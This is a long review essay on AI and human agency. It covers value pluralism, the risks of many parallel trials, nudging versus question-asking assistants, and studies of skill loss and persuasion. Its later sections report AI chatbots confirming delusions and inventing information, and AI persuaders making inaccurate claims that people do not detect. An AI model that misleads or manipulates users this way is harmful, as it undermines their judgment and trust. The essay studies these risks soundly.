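An AI system that maximised a single total would need an exchange rate between such goods, and whoever set the rate would be deciding for everyone else. But people still have to make trade-offs without a common unit, as when a hospital with a fixed budget chooses between hip replacements and care for the dying. McCord would leave that choice to human judgment, which is harder to check than a calculation.

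Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and question whether people would ever agree on values. Most of them, including Séb Krier, work at Google DeepMind, but they write in a personal capacity. They think much alignment research rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and no bias or coercion, would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians replaced to get other consistent geometries, including one that describes the surface of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues want to see what AI safety looks like without assuming convergence.

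Leibo and colleagues criticise "coherent extrapolated volition", a goal for AI proposed in 2004 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He suggested that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Leibo and colleagues compare a researcher with this goal to an astronomer trying to see a distant truth clearly. They would rather work like tailors, and they borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large, many-coloured quilt whose patches are communities with different values.

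Laws, customs and institutions hold together people who disagree. Drivers who disagree about everything else can share a road because they follow the same traffic rules, and someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because she accepts the court's authority. On this view, alignment means managing conflict. The same AI model may have to behave differently in different places, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant could be unacceptable from technical support. An assistant that behaved the same way everywhere would have to be bland enough for the strictest setting.

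Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems get more information about their surroundings, that communities shape the rules for the systems they use, and that the systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They would divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They care more about preventing any person, AI or alliance from gaining overwhelming power than about perfecting any one AI's motives.

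They have good evidence for lasting disagreement, but some of their philosophy goes further than their proposals require. They largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion because they think each culture has its own standards of evidence. This is awkward, because they cite empirical studies to show that disagreements persist, and later separate disputes that better information might settle from those it wouldn't. A humble developer could accept their proposals for the simpler reason that people are unlikely to reach agreement soon enough for AI to rely on it.

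Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists. They compare society to a quilt, which needs strong stitching whatever its pattern, and argue that researchers can study rigorously which institutions hold a society together. But someone still has to decide which communities' norms can stand. One of their examples is school desegregation, which the American federal government enforced over the norms of local communities. Few people now regret that it did. Leibo and colleagues expect the company that makes a general-purpose model to set the basic safety limits within which everyone else customises it, which would give the company similar power.

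Techno-humanists are humble about different things. Ngo wants a science of what people value. McCord rejects moral systems, but describes philosophy as a search for truth and hopes that people can find some. Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is a single moral truth to find.

### When do many attempts help?

If nobody knows the best way to use AI, it seems sensible to let many people try, but how sensible depends on what happens when someone fails. A simple calculation, not taken from the sources, illustrates this. Suppose ten groups independently try to build a good AI tutor, and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose each group instead has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so there is a 9.6% chance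 of at least one disaster.

| Independent groups | At least one success, at 20% each | At least one disaster, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

After the first twenty groups, more attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success, while the chance of disaster keeps rising. Many trials help when failures stay local and other people can copy the successes, but they hurt when one failure reaches everyone. A bad AI tutor can set a class back a year, but other schools can avoid it and adopt a good one. If one group in a hundred releases a deadly engineered virus, the other ninety-nine groups' caution won't protect anyone.

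Nielsen calls the most dangerous cases "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one under existing institutions, and sooner with the help of superhuman AI. He adds that a recipe's danger depends partly on its surroundings, since a disease that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is already immune. Vaccines and better computer security can therefore turn some global dangers into local ones. This is a strong argument for resilience, although Nielsen thinks some recipes may be impossible to defend against.

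The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent. If ten schools use the same model with the same flaw, and their projects all succeed or fail together, the chance that any succeeds is still only 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of computer worms in the 2000s, which could infect so many machines because the machines all ran Microsoft Windows. The quilt could have the same weakness, because Leibo and colleagues allow a single general model to serve as the template for many local ones, and a hidden fault in the template could affect every patch.

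The figures also don't show that one group would be safer than ten. A single authority with an 11% chance of causing a disaster would be more dangerous than ten groups at 1% each, and it might well be careless without rivals to expose its mistakes. Even a careful authority that took a 1% risk every year would have a cumulative risk of 9.6% after a decade. But groups racing each other may cut corners, and if that raised each group's risk to 2%, the total for ten would be 18%. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends largely on whether competition makes each developer more or less careful.

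### Humility cuts both ways

Tyler Cowen, an economist and founding fellow of the Cosmos Institute, drew a bolder conclusion from ignorance. He thinks society should go ahead with AI, in an argument that Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes at length. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would change, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He considers human extinction one distant possibility among many, and suspects it seems more likely than it is because destruction is easy to describe.

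Scott Alexander argues that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict the outcome, but that uncertainty wouldn't comfort anyone. He doesn't think history settles the matter either. AI could belong with past major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, or with the dozen or so cases he counts in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.

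Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but a person who doesn't know whether a car is red, blue or green can't give each colour 50%. His main objection doesn't depend on this rule, though. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* applied the point to both sides, saying radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

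Techno-humanists should apply humility to their own confidence that markets will adapt, or that a new model is safe to release, as well as to predictions of disaster. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track". The essay of the same title is more careful and presents its forecasts as the median outcome. In April 2025 it described unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents, yet by March 2026 Crawford was managing three or four of them at once. This shows how quickly a careful assessment can become outdated, but it doesn't refute the forecast of slow economic change, which Narayanan and Kapoor would keep even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

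Expertise can also produce false reassurance. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Ngo accepts the symmetry. He doesn't know whether new technology will favour attackers or defenders, and thinks nobody else does either, because the answer depends on uses that no one has invented yet. But unlike McCord, he concludes that if people don't understand how AI systems form their motives, they should find out before making those systems much more powerful. He sees his disagreement with techno-optimists as one about the order of the steps, since both sides want the benefits in the end.

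Hoffman and Beato would reply that people learn about a technology by using it. Epic's sepsis tool looked sound until hospitals tried it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are generally hard to identify before deployment. This is a good argument for small trials but not for a national release, since a trial in two hospitals would have exposed the fault just as well.

Another reply is that the officials who would decide when people understood enough are fallible too. The American government once restricted strong encryption because criminals could use it. After court rulings and changes of policy lifted the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An excessive ban can do great harm, and people may never notice what they have missed. Still, the government could reverse its mistake on encryption, whereas nobody may be able to reverse the release of a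 dangerous AI. Precaution isn't always easy to reverse either. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand state power over what people can build and publish.

Decentralisers can also answer that many independent people are more likely than one authority to notice a mistake and try something else. This argument doesn't require trusting markets to get things right. It is their best reply, but it works only if people can still correct the mistake.

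### What a humble developer or regulator would do

*Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* (Gorichanaz, 2024) describes humility as an accurate view of one's strengths and weaknesses, somewhere between arrogance and diffidence, so a company can be humble without pretending to know nothing. The paper recommends the piecemeal approach of the architect Christopher Alexander, who planned the University of Oregon's campus. Small changes make it easier to see what worked, and they give people time to adapt. Institutions often favour large projects instead. A university may find millions for a new building more easily than a modest sum for repairs, and investors in AI may prefer building a giant new model to gradually improving an old one.

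A humble developer would begin by asking how far a failure could spread. It might, for example, try an AI tutor in a few very different schools, keep the old lessons available, and publish the failures so that other developers could avoid them. It would demand far stronger evidence before publishing a powerful model's files, because it could never recall them. It would also write down in advance which results would make it stop, because once it had spent the money, it would be tempted to explain bad results away.

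Developers would face a hard choice about how much personal data to give AI systems. Leibo and colleagues want systems to know a user's region, social role and local customs so that they behave appropriately. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against giving systems more sensitive data in the hope that they will make better safety decisions, because the data also gives them more power. Processing the data on the user's own device, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, would protect the user's privacy but wouldn't settle how much the system should know about them.

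A humble regulator would spend more on finding things out. It could require companies to report failures, and fund joint studies by researchers who disagree. It would write rules for particular tasks instead of whole industries, since an insurer may use AI both to read scanned forms and to reject claims. It would also want safeguards that work without a forecast. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, new curbs included circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall sharply, whatever the cause.

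If a single failure could affect everyone, a regulator would have more reason to restrict AI before any harm occurred. It would say what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction, and check that the restriction didn't leave the whole country dependent on one company's model. It would also screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps stop people from making a dangerous virus whether or not AI helped design it.

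## What does it mean to preserve human agency?

Anyone who changes jobs may have to consider pensions, tax, housing and schools, and an AI assistant could work through all of this for them. Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that such help creates a dilemma. If people refuse it, they may lose agency, because they can't keep up with the choices they face or with competitors who use AI. If they accept it, they may lose autonomy, because the priorities behind their choices are less and less their own. He thinks each loss tends to lead to the other.

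One seemingly easy answer is to have AI improve people's well-being and assume that well-being includes whatever is valuable about agency and autonomy. Koralus thinks governments have already tried this on a small scale through nudging.

### Nudging everyone at once

A nudge changes what people do without changing the options open to them. For example, if an employer enrols all its staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out, more of them will end up with a pension than if they had to sign up. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped popularise nudging, argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice reaches people in some form. He counts even a gust of wind or a romantic moon as "choice architecture". Koralus replies that one might as well call uncharted rainforest "garden architecture". He adds that the wording of a choice often makes little difference, and cites researchers who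 argue that no evidence for nudges remains after correcting for journals' preference for publishing positive results.

Even weak nudges are a concern when they come from an assistant that people consult about everything, because it could steer all of those decisions, whereas a pension default affects only one. The assistant wouldn't need clever wording, since it could just leave an option out.

Koralus worries most about what people would stop learning. Like Hayek, he values markets and science because they let many people try different things and correct one another. He points out that in the mid-twentieth century, many employees could safely take whatever pension their employer gave them. When pension systems changed, people who had never had to plan for retirement suddenly had to. A well-chosen default helps them today but may leave them just as unprepared for the next change. A central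 AI system would apply its model of the world to millions of choices, so fewer people would try what the model ruled out and discover that it was wrong.

Nudges also become harder to challenge when each person gets a different one. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control and annoy everyone else, so Sunstein suggests that AI could tailor such nudges to the individual. But if one shopper sees a warning and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back* (2023), describe a Facebook study that altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to see how other people's emotions affected them. Facebook didn't ask their permission, and a user who saw gloomier posts that week had no way of knowing why.

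Koralus warns that nudging on this scale could turn soft paternalism into "soft totalitarianism". His argument is strongest when a few systems apply the same criteria to everyone. Competition between assistants would make a single mistake less likely to affect the whole country, but each assistant could still nudge its own users, and its maker would profit if they came to rely on it.

### An assistant that asks questions

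Koralus's alternative starts from a puzzle that philosophers give to first-year students. A woman sees noon on her watch and believes that it is noon. She is right, but the watch is broken. Did she know the time? Many students arrive thinking that knowledge is a true belief with a good reason behind it, and this case changes their minds. Koralus thinks the new opinion is the student's own, even though someone else asked the question.

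In his theory of reasoning, people seek "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for questioning), a state in which further questions won't overturn their judgments. A question from outside respects someone's autonomy if it helps her reach this equilibrium. She doesn't have to consider every possible question, because trying to would leave her unable to decide anything. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, doesn't need to ask whether there is a better dinner elsewhere.

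A question can also manipulate someone. Koralus imagines ordering dinner through an app in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables, and he would stand by that choice if he thought about it. But the app asks whether he has seen what's most popular today, and he orders that instead because he is afraid of missing out.

He therefore wants AI to work like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the main objections to a student's view but doesn't push her own. Users would own their assistants, and their conversations would be private enough to protect freedom of thought. He cites a study as an early sign that this is possible, in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The study is evidence that AI can change minds, but it doesn't show that people became better at judging for themselves.

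### Choosing a medical treatment

A hypothetical patient, a retired teacher, has a slow-growing prostate cancer. His doctors offer him surgery now, or regular monitoring with treatment later if the cancer grows. Surgery could leave him incontinent or impotent. Monitoring puts off those risks, but he would have to live with a cancer that might spread. His doctors consider both options reasonable, so the decision depends on what matters to him.

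A nudging assistant predicts that the patient will be more satisfied with surgery than with monitoring. It lists surgery first, mentions that most men his age choose it, and reserves a surgery date that he can cancel. Everything it tells him is true. He keeps the date, and he may be happy with the result. But when his daughter asks why he decided against monitoring, he can only say that the assistant seemed to favour surgery.

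Suppose a man with cancer is choosing between monitoring and surgery that could leave him incontinent. An assistant designed to ask questions gives him the facts about both options and asks which outcome he would find harder to live with. He says he couldn't bear knowing that the cancer was there. The assistant asks how he copes with his heart condition, which doctors have monitored for years, and he realises that he forgets about it between appointments. It then asks what incontinence would stop him from doing, and he thinks of his choir. He chooses monitoring and can tell his daughter why. Another man might answer the same questions and choose surgery.

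But the assistant could have steered him by choosing different questions. If it had asked only about his fear of the cancer spreading, he would probably have chosen surgery and still felt that the decision was his own. Koralus accepts that a tutor's opinions influence which questions she asks. He requires the assistant itself to seek the truth, and he wants it to draw on communities that have learned which questions matter in their subject, which here might be cancer specialists and former patients. Even so, a patient can't easily recognise a loaded set of questions, because he would have to know what it left out. A second opinion would help, which is a good reason for Koralus's proposal that many assistants compete.

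### Four meanings of agency

Whether AI has increased the teacher's agency depends on what "agency" means. Crawford, Hoffman and McCord each use the word differently. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who isn't a techno-humanist but shares their concern, adds a political meaning.

| | What agency involves | The patient has more of it when |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Command of nature, and the choices it opens up | An effective treatment exists |
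| Hoffman | Making choices and influencing one's own life | He can learn about his options and get the one he wants |
| McCord | Independent judgment, which takes practice | He can weigh the options and explain his decision |
| Acemoglu | Decisions that shape one's life, including a say in shared ones | Patients influence what researchers study |

Crawford uses "agency" to mean what humanity can do as well as what individuals can choose. Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, part 1* contrasts ironmakers who had no thermometers and ran their furnaces by instinct with scientists who used satellites, balloons and several sciences to trace ozone damage to chemicals in aerosols. Crawford doesn't accept that depending on machines makes people slaves to them, since by that standard a peasant is a slave to the weather. He admits that some people feel "adrift on a sea of options", but he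 blames poor guidance and asks parents, teachers and moralists to provide better. McCord would ask whether people who rarely make their own decisions could still use that guidance.

Hoffman's definition of agency in an interview with Fast Company also includes the ability "to configure our environment". Someone who lets AI plan his day may gain agency by his definition, because he gets more of what he wants.

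For McCord, agency in this sense isn't enough without autonomy, and autonomy is a skill. Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* treats the local initiative that Tocqueville admired in America as practice in judgment. New Englanders founded schools, built bridges and organised fire brigades, while people in France waited for approval from Paris. Tocqueville concluded that people who depend on others for every choice gradually lose the ability to choose, and he called the gentle rule that results "soft despotism". He also feared that the pressure of majority opinion would make people stop thinking for themselves, and Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* applies this fear to AI as well. An AI assistant could both manage people's affairs, as the state did in Tocqueville's day, and shape their thoughts, as public opinion did.

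Wilhelm von Humboldt, a German philosopher of the same era, wanted each person to develop all their abilities into a "complete and consistent whole". He thought this required freedom and a variety of experiences, so the state should protect people's rights and otherwise leave them alone. McCord, in *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, similarly asks whether a life remains ours if AI pursues our aims for us. Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career* compares self-government to a muscle and recommends practising it. For example, a designer might sometimes sketch by hand, and a doctor might sometimes work out a diagnosis without AI. The doctor should then check her answer against the AI's, so that mistakes she makes while practising don't harm her patients.

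Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) suggests that practice matters because agents learn by acting and comparing the result with what they expected. A manager who lets an AI system negotiate every contract never finds out whether her own approach would have worked. Experiments are needed to show how quickly judgment weakens without practice.

In the abstract of a 2024 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, Acemoglu describes agency as people's ability to make decisions that shape their lives. But many of those decisions are collective. Acemoglu and Johnson recall that in the late 1980s there was very little research into treatments for AIDS. Activists organised, politicians began to fund research, and by the late 1990s patients had drugs that slowed the disease. Until those drugs were developed, patients could not choose them, however good their own judgment was.

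In *Two Models for Agentic AI*, Acemoglu (2025) hopes for AI that advises people and fears autonomous agents that make decisions for them. An assistant that nudges a patient toward a choice is a problem for this distinction, because it influences the decision even though it only gives advice and leaves the final decision to the patient.

People can gain agency in one sense while losing it in another. According to the Cosmos Institute's essay on careers, about 80% of free workers in the early American economy were self-employed, compared with about 10% of Americans today. Industry gave their descendants far more power over nature and more kinds of work to choose from, which increased their agency in Crawford's sense. But most of them now work under someone else's direction, which is a loss in McCord's sense. The loss is easy to exaggerate, since a farmer's son often had little choice about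 becoming a farmer, and the 80% figure excludes enslaved people.

AI could also improve each person's decisions while reducing the knowledge people share. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) describes a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to a shared stock of knowledge. For example, a patient who researches his illness may post what he learned on a forum. If AI gives him a good answer, he has less reason to do the research and may have nothing to post. In the model, more accurate AI can eventually leave everyone worse off. This is only a possibility. The model assumes that AI can't add to general knowledge itself, and the result depends largely on how much less effort people would make, which nobody has measured.

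### What is good judgment for?

McCord's emphasis on independent judgment raises the question of what people should use it for. The philosopher R. J. Snell takes up this question in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), a reply to McCord's essay on pessimism and accelerationism. McCord wrote that reason should act as an umpire between competing views. Snell answers that an umpire has to understand the purpose of the game as well as the physics of the ball. He argues that people can use logic to work out how to reach a goal, but not to decide which goals are worth having.

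Snell argues that nobody can say whether a technology helps or harms people without a substantial account of what a good human life is. In his view, McCord can't supply that account because he treats reason as a neutral method, so his third way can't settle the dispute between pessimists and accelerationists. Snell doesn't think reading great books will fix this, because the books contradict one another and a reader needs a tradition within which to weigh them. He recommends Aristotle's tradition, in which ethics guides people from what they are to what they could become, but accepts that many people will prefer another.

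The Cosmos Institute's essay on self-direction begins to answer Snell, though without mentioning Snell. It makes a substantial claim about the good life by calling autonomy the central human good and arguing that nobody can receive friendship, wisdom or creative work ready-made. But the essay relies on Aristotle, Humboldt and Mill, who disagree about where self-direction should lead. Aristotle thought all human beings share a final end, Humboldt valued their diversity, and Mill didn't promise that people who choose freely will choose well. Snell could still ask what counts as deliberating well, since the essay defines autonomy as the capacity "to deliberate well about how to live".

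McCord can reply that a society doesn't need to agree on the good life to protect people's ability to look for it. This is a good defence of a political rule, and Snell's alternative would be harder to defend as one, because many citizens would reject a policy based on Aristotle. The reply works less well for someone designing an assistant, because the teacher's assistant needed some idea of what matters in a life to treat his choir as relevant and ignore thousands of other things.

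Koralus is closer to Snell than McCord is, because he expects communities to work out which questions matter, much as Snell expects traditions to. But a community can ask bad questions. An assistant that learned from a group of vaccine conspiracy theorists might leave its user with opinions that survived every question the group asked. Koralus would say that such a group isn't seeking the truth, but someone has to judge that, and he wants users to decide which communities to join.

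### Is delegation a loss of autonomy?

Delegating a decision can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Someone who hires an accountant has decided to spend her evenings with her children rather than on her tax return. If she had to make every decision herself, she would have less control over her life.

Koralus can accept some delegation to AI. He notes that people who stock their fridge with care can eat whatever they find there without much thought, because they would approve of the choice if they thought about it. An AI assistant could play the same role if its users set it up to reflect what they care about. Delegating to it preserves their autonomy as long as they can still check the results and take the decision back.

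Cosmos Institute's *A World Unobserved* offers a test for when delegation has gone too far. Someone has outsourced her judgment if she adopts a conclusion and can't explain what would change her mind. This test is too strict for ordinary life, since most patients couldn't say what evidence would count against a drug they take. A fairer test is whether they know what would make them change doctors.

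AI makes even this test harder to pass. An accountant doesn't usually advise her clients on whether to keep using accountants, but people may ask an AI assistant about everything, including how much to rely on it. Koralus warns that such a system could gradually change the standards by which its users judge it. So the objection defeats any general suspicion of delegation, but doesn't show that people could withdraw from delegation this broad.

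### What if people would rather not choose?

In *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, Bi (2025) describes a friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat, what to write to women on dating apps and what to do each day. Bi, who runs Cosmos with McCord, calls him one of the smartest people he knows. The friend does this because the advice is good, and the restaurants are better than the ones he finds himself. This is only one anecdote, but the appeal is easy to understand.

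The Cosmos Institute's essay on self-direction cites Mill's view that autonomy is part of a happy life as well as a means to it. On this view, better results don't automatically make up for losing autonomy. This won't persuade the friend, who doesn't miss his autonomy. Another reply is that some results depend on who did the choosing. A meal tastes the same whoever picked the restaurant, but if ChatGPT writes his messages to a woman, she may be attracted by humour that isn't his, and he won't have learned how to talk to her by the time they meet.

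The institute also argues that people value autonomy less when they don't exercise it, so the friend's contentment proves little. That may be partly true, but it would let a critic dismiss anyone who disagreed. Overruling the friend's preference for the sake of his autonomy would also be paternalistic. Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that showed them warnings they disliked, but his own proposal could have the same problem. Many people who ask where to eat want the name of a restaurant and would find a Socratic conversation tiresome. He wants assistants to demand as little mental effort as possible, but he has no evidence that people would choose one that questions them over one that answers. For choices like restaurants, techno-humanists have no good reason to object to the friend's preference.

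### Whose agency?

The term "human agency" can also hide conflicts between people's interests. A dam that gives a city electricity may flood a village and still add to humanity's command of nature. Hoffman tells a story with a similar conflict, between authors and readers. Socrates distrusted writing because an author can't choose his readers or correct their mistakes, but readers gained a great deal from books, partly because authors lost that control.

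DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by a small American nonprofit, describes a hypothetical clerk who oversees software that ranks housing applicants. She is formally in control because she can move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and can't see what the software ignored. The applicants can't explain their circumstances to anyone, and giving the clerk a better assistant wouldn't necessarily change that.

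The best reply is to specify who should have power over which decision. Here, the applicants could have a right to see the reasons for their ranking and to appeal to someone with time to listen. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), Acemoglu argues that to be free, people need not only to be left alone but also to be protected from those with far more power, which individuals can't do for themselves. The host, Tyler Cowen, would leave most policy to an educated elite and make everyone else feel included enough not to bring down the system. Acemoglu rejects this because he thinks a population can't be free under a clear hierarchy, even one based on education.

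The reply is still incomplete, because giving the applicants more time and a right of appeal might mean housing fewer of them this month. The definitions from Crawford, Hoffman and McCord provide no way to weigh one person's agency against another's. Acemoglu admits he has no perfect rule for cases where values clash, and would have society look for a temporary consensus. The applicants would need a say in forming that consensus too.

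## What have studies found about AI's effect on human agency?

The Cosmos Institute compares self-government to a muscle that people have to exercise. If the comparison is right, people who rely on AI should get worse at judging for themselves, and researchers have begun to look for signs of this. They have measured exam grades, quiz scores, changes of opinion and what people type to a chatbot. These are easier to count than autonomy, which they have not measured directly.

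### Do people keep their skills?

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school maths students. Some practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a "GPT Tutor" that the researchers had instructed to protect learning, and some without AI. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. While they had access, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor 127% higher. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

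The practice grades made the ordinary chatbot look helpful when it was doing harm. They also made the tutor look like an enormous success, although it mainly left students about as capable as they would have been without it. A school that judged AI by the quality of homework would have kept either chatbot. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the chatbots covered only about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, so the experiment can't show what happens to students who use AI for everything.

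Experienced professionals can also learn less with AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had 52 software developers complete two short tasks with a programming library (a set of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A random half had a GPT-4o assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. (The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the 4.15 points it reports on a 27-point quiz come to about 15%.) All the developers with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

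Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the same assistant, with very different results.

| What the developer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
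| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would have raised anyone else's score. The overall gap between developers with and without the assistant is better evidence, because they were assigned at random.

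Both experiments tested whether people learn something new. The muscle comparison is about people losing an ability they already have, which takes longer to observe. Two studies that Shen and Tamkin review come a little closer to testing that loss. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's writing at work but not their performance on later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues found the same with management consultants doing data science, and compared AI to an exoskeleton, which leaves its wearer no stronger or weaker once it is removed.

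Non-experimental evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people develop elite skills, found that newer cohorts practise in a way that is consistent with using AI. The change came from these newcomers, since established users hadn't switched to this style, but the paper doesn't claim that AI caused it. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that other researchers had not yet reviewed. The paper adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that teaches them, and it raises the worry that this "cognitive surrender" extends from word problems to writing and science.

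Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever she wants because she has GPS. They think the loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. By that standard, being able to notice when AI is wrong matters a great deal.

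### Do they still check the output?

Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test this skill. They left out code writing, which AI can do, and tested whether developers could read code, explain the ideas behind it and find mistakes. The gap between developers with and without AI was widest on finding mistakes. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably how they learned. The people who scored lowest cared whether their code was right, but they kept asking the assistant to check it for them.

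A quiz can test whether people are able to check AI's work, but not whether they actually do. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which people who often use AI show weaker critical thinking, and office workers report putting in less mental effort when they use it. These surveys can't show that AI use is the cause, since people who dislike mental effort may use AI more.

Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, working with automated summaries to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Like Bi's friend, who asks ChatGPT what to write to women on dating apps, some users relied on Claude for romantic messages. They asked for the next message 50 or 100 times in one conversation, and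 Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. In conversations where people handed over decisions like this, they very often accepted Claude's answers without question and fairly rarely disagreed.

Such conversations were a small minority. The most common severe problem, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

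These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. A break-up message that Claude wrote, for example, may say exactly what the sender wanted to say. The ratings are also imprecise and cover only one company's product. Sharma and colleagues searched for worrying conversations, so their results can't show how often people check AI's work in general.

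### Do assistants help people judge for themselves?

If users often accept what they read, the assistant's responses matter a lot. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models for six behaviours that could support a user's agency. One model wrote 500 imaginary user messages for each behaviour, and another marked the replies against a list of faults. In the learning test, a student asks for help with a problem but doesn't want the answer, and an assistant that gives it anyway loses seven of its ten starting points.

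The models averaged 34% on this test. A typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer. This would count as a failure by both Hoffman's and McCord's definitions of agency, since the student didn't get the help she asked for. The models averaged 40% on a test of correcting false statements, where the typical reply neither repeated the user's mistake nor pointed it out. The lowest average, 24%, was for asking a clarifying question when a request left out something important, though the newest models did much better.

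The definitions of agency lead to different judgments in another test, where a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Most models hesitated and then recommended something, and the average score was 39%. Sturgeon and colleagues mark this down because they think the decision should come from the user. Hoffman could object that the user wanted a recommendation and got one. The score therefore depends on a view about agency that techno-humanists dispute.

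Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency. They had 468 people grade some of the replies, and the AI grader agreed with the average human grade more closely than individual people did. They ask developers not to treat the scores as targets. The benchmark covers only single replies to invented users, so a high score doesn't show that an assistant makes anyone more capable.

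### Can AI change people's minds without their noticing?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

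Human debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, and about 12 with them.

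The number of claims predicted how far people's opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate, so an AI could mislead them without their noticing. The experiments don't show whether people noticed their own opinions changing.

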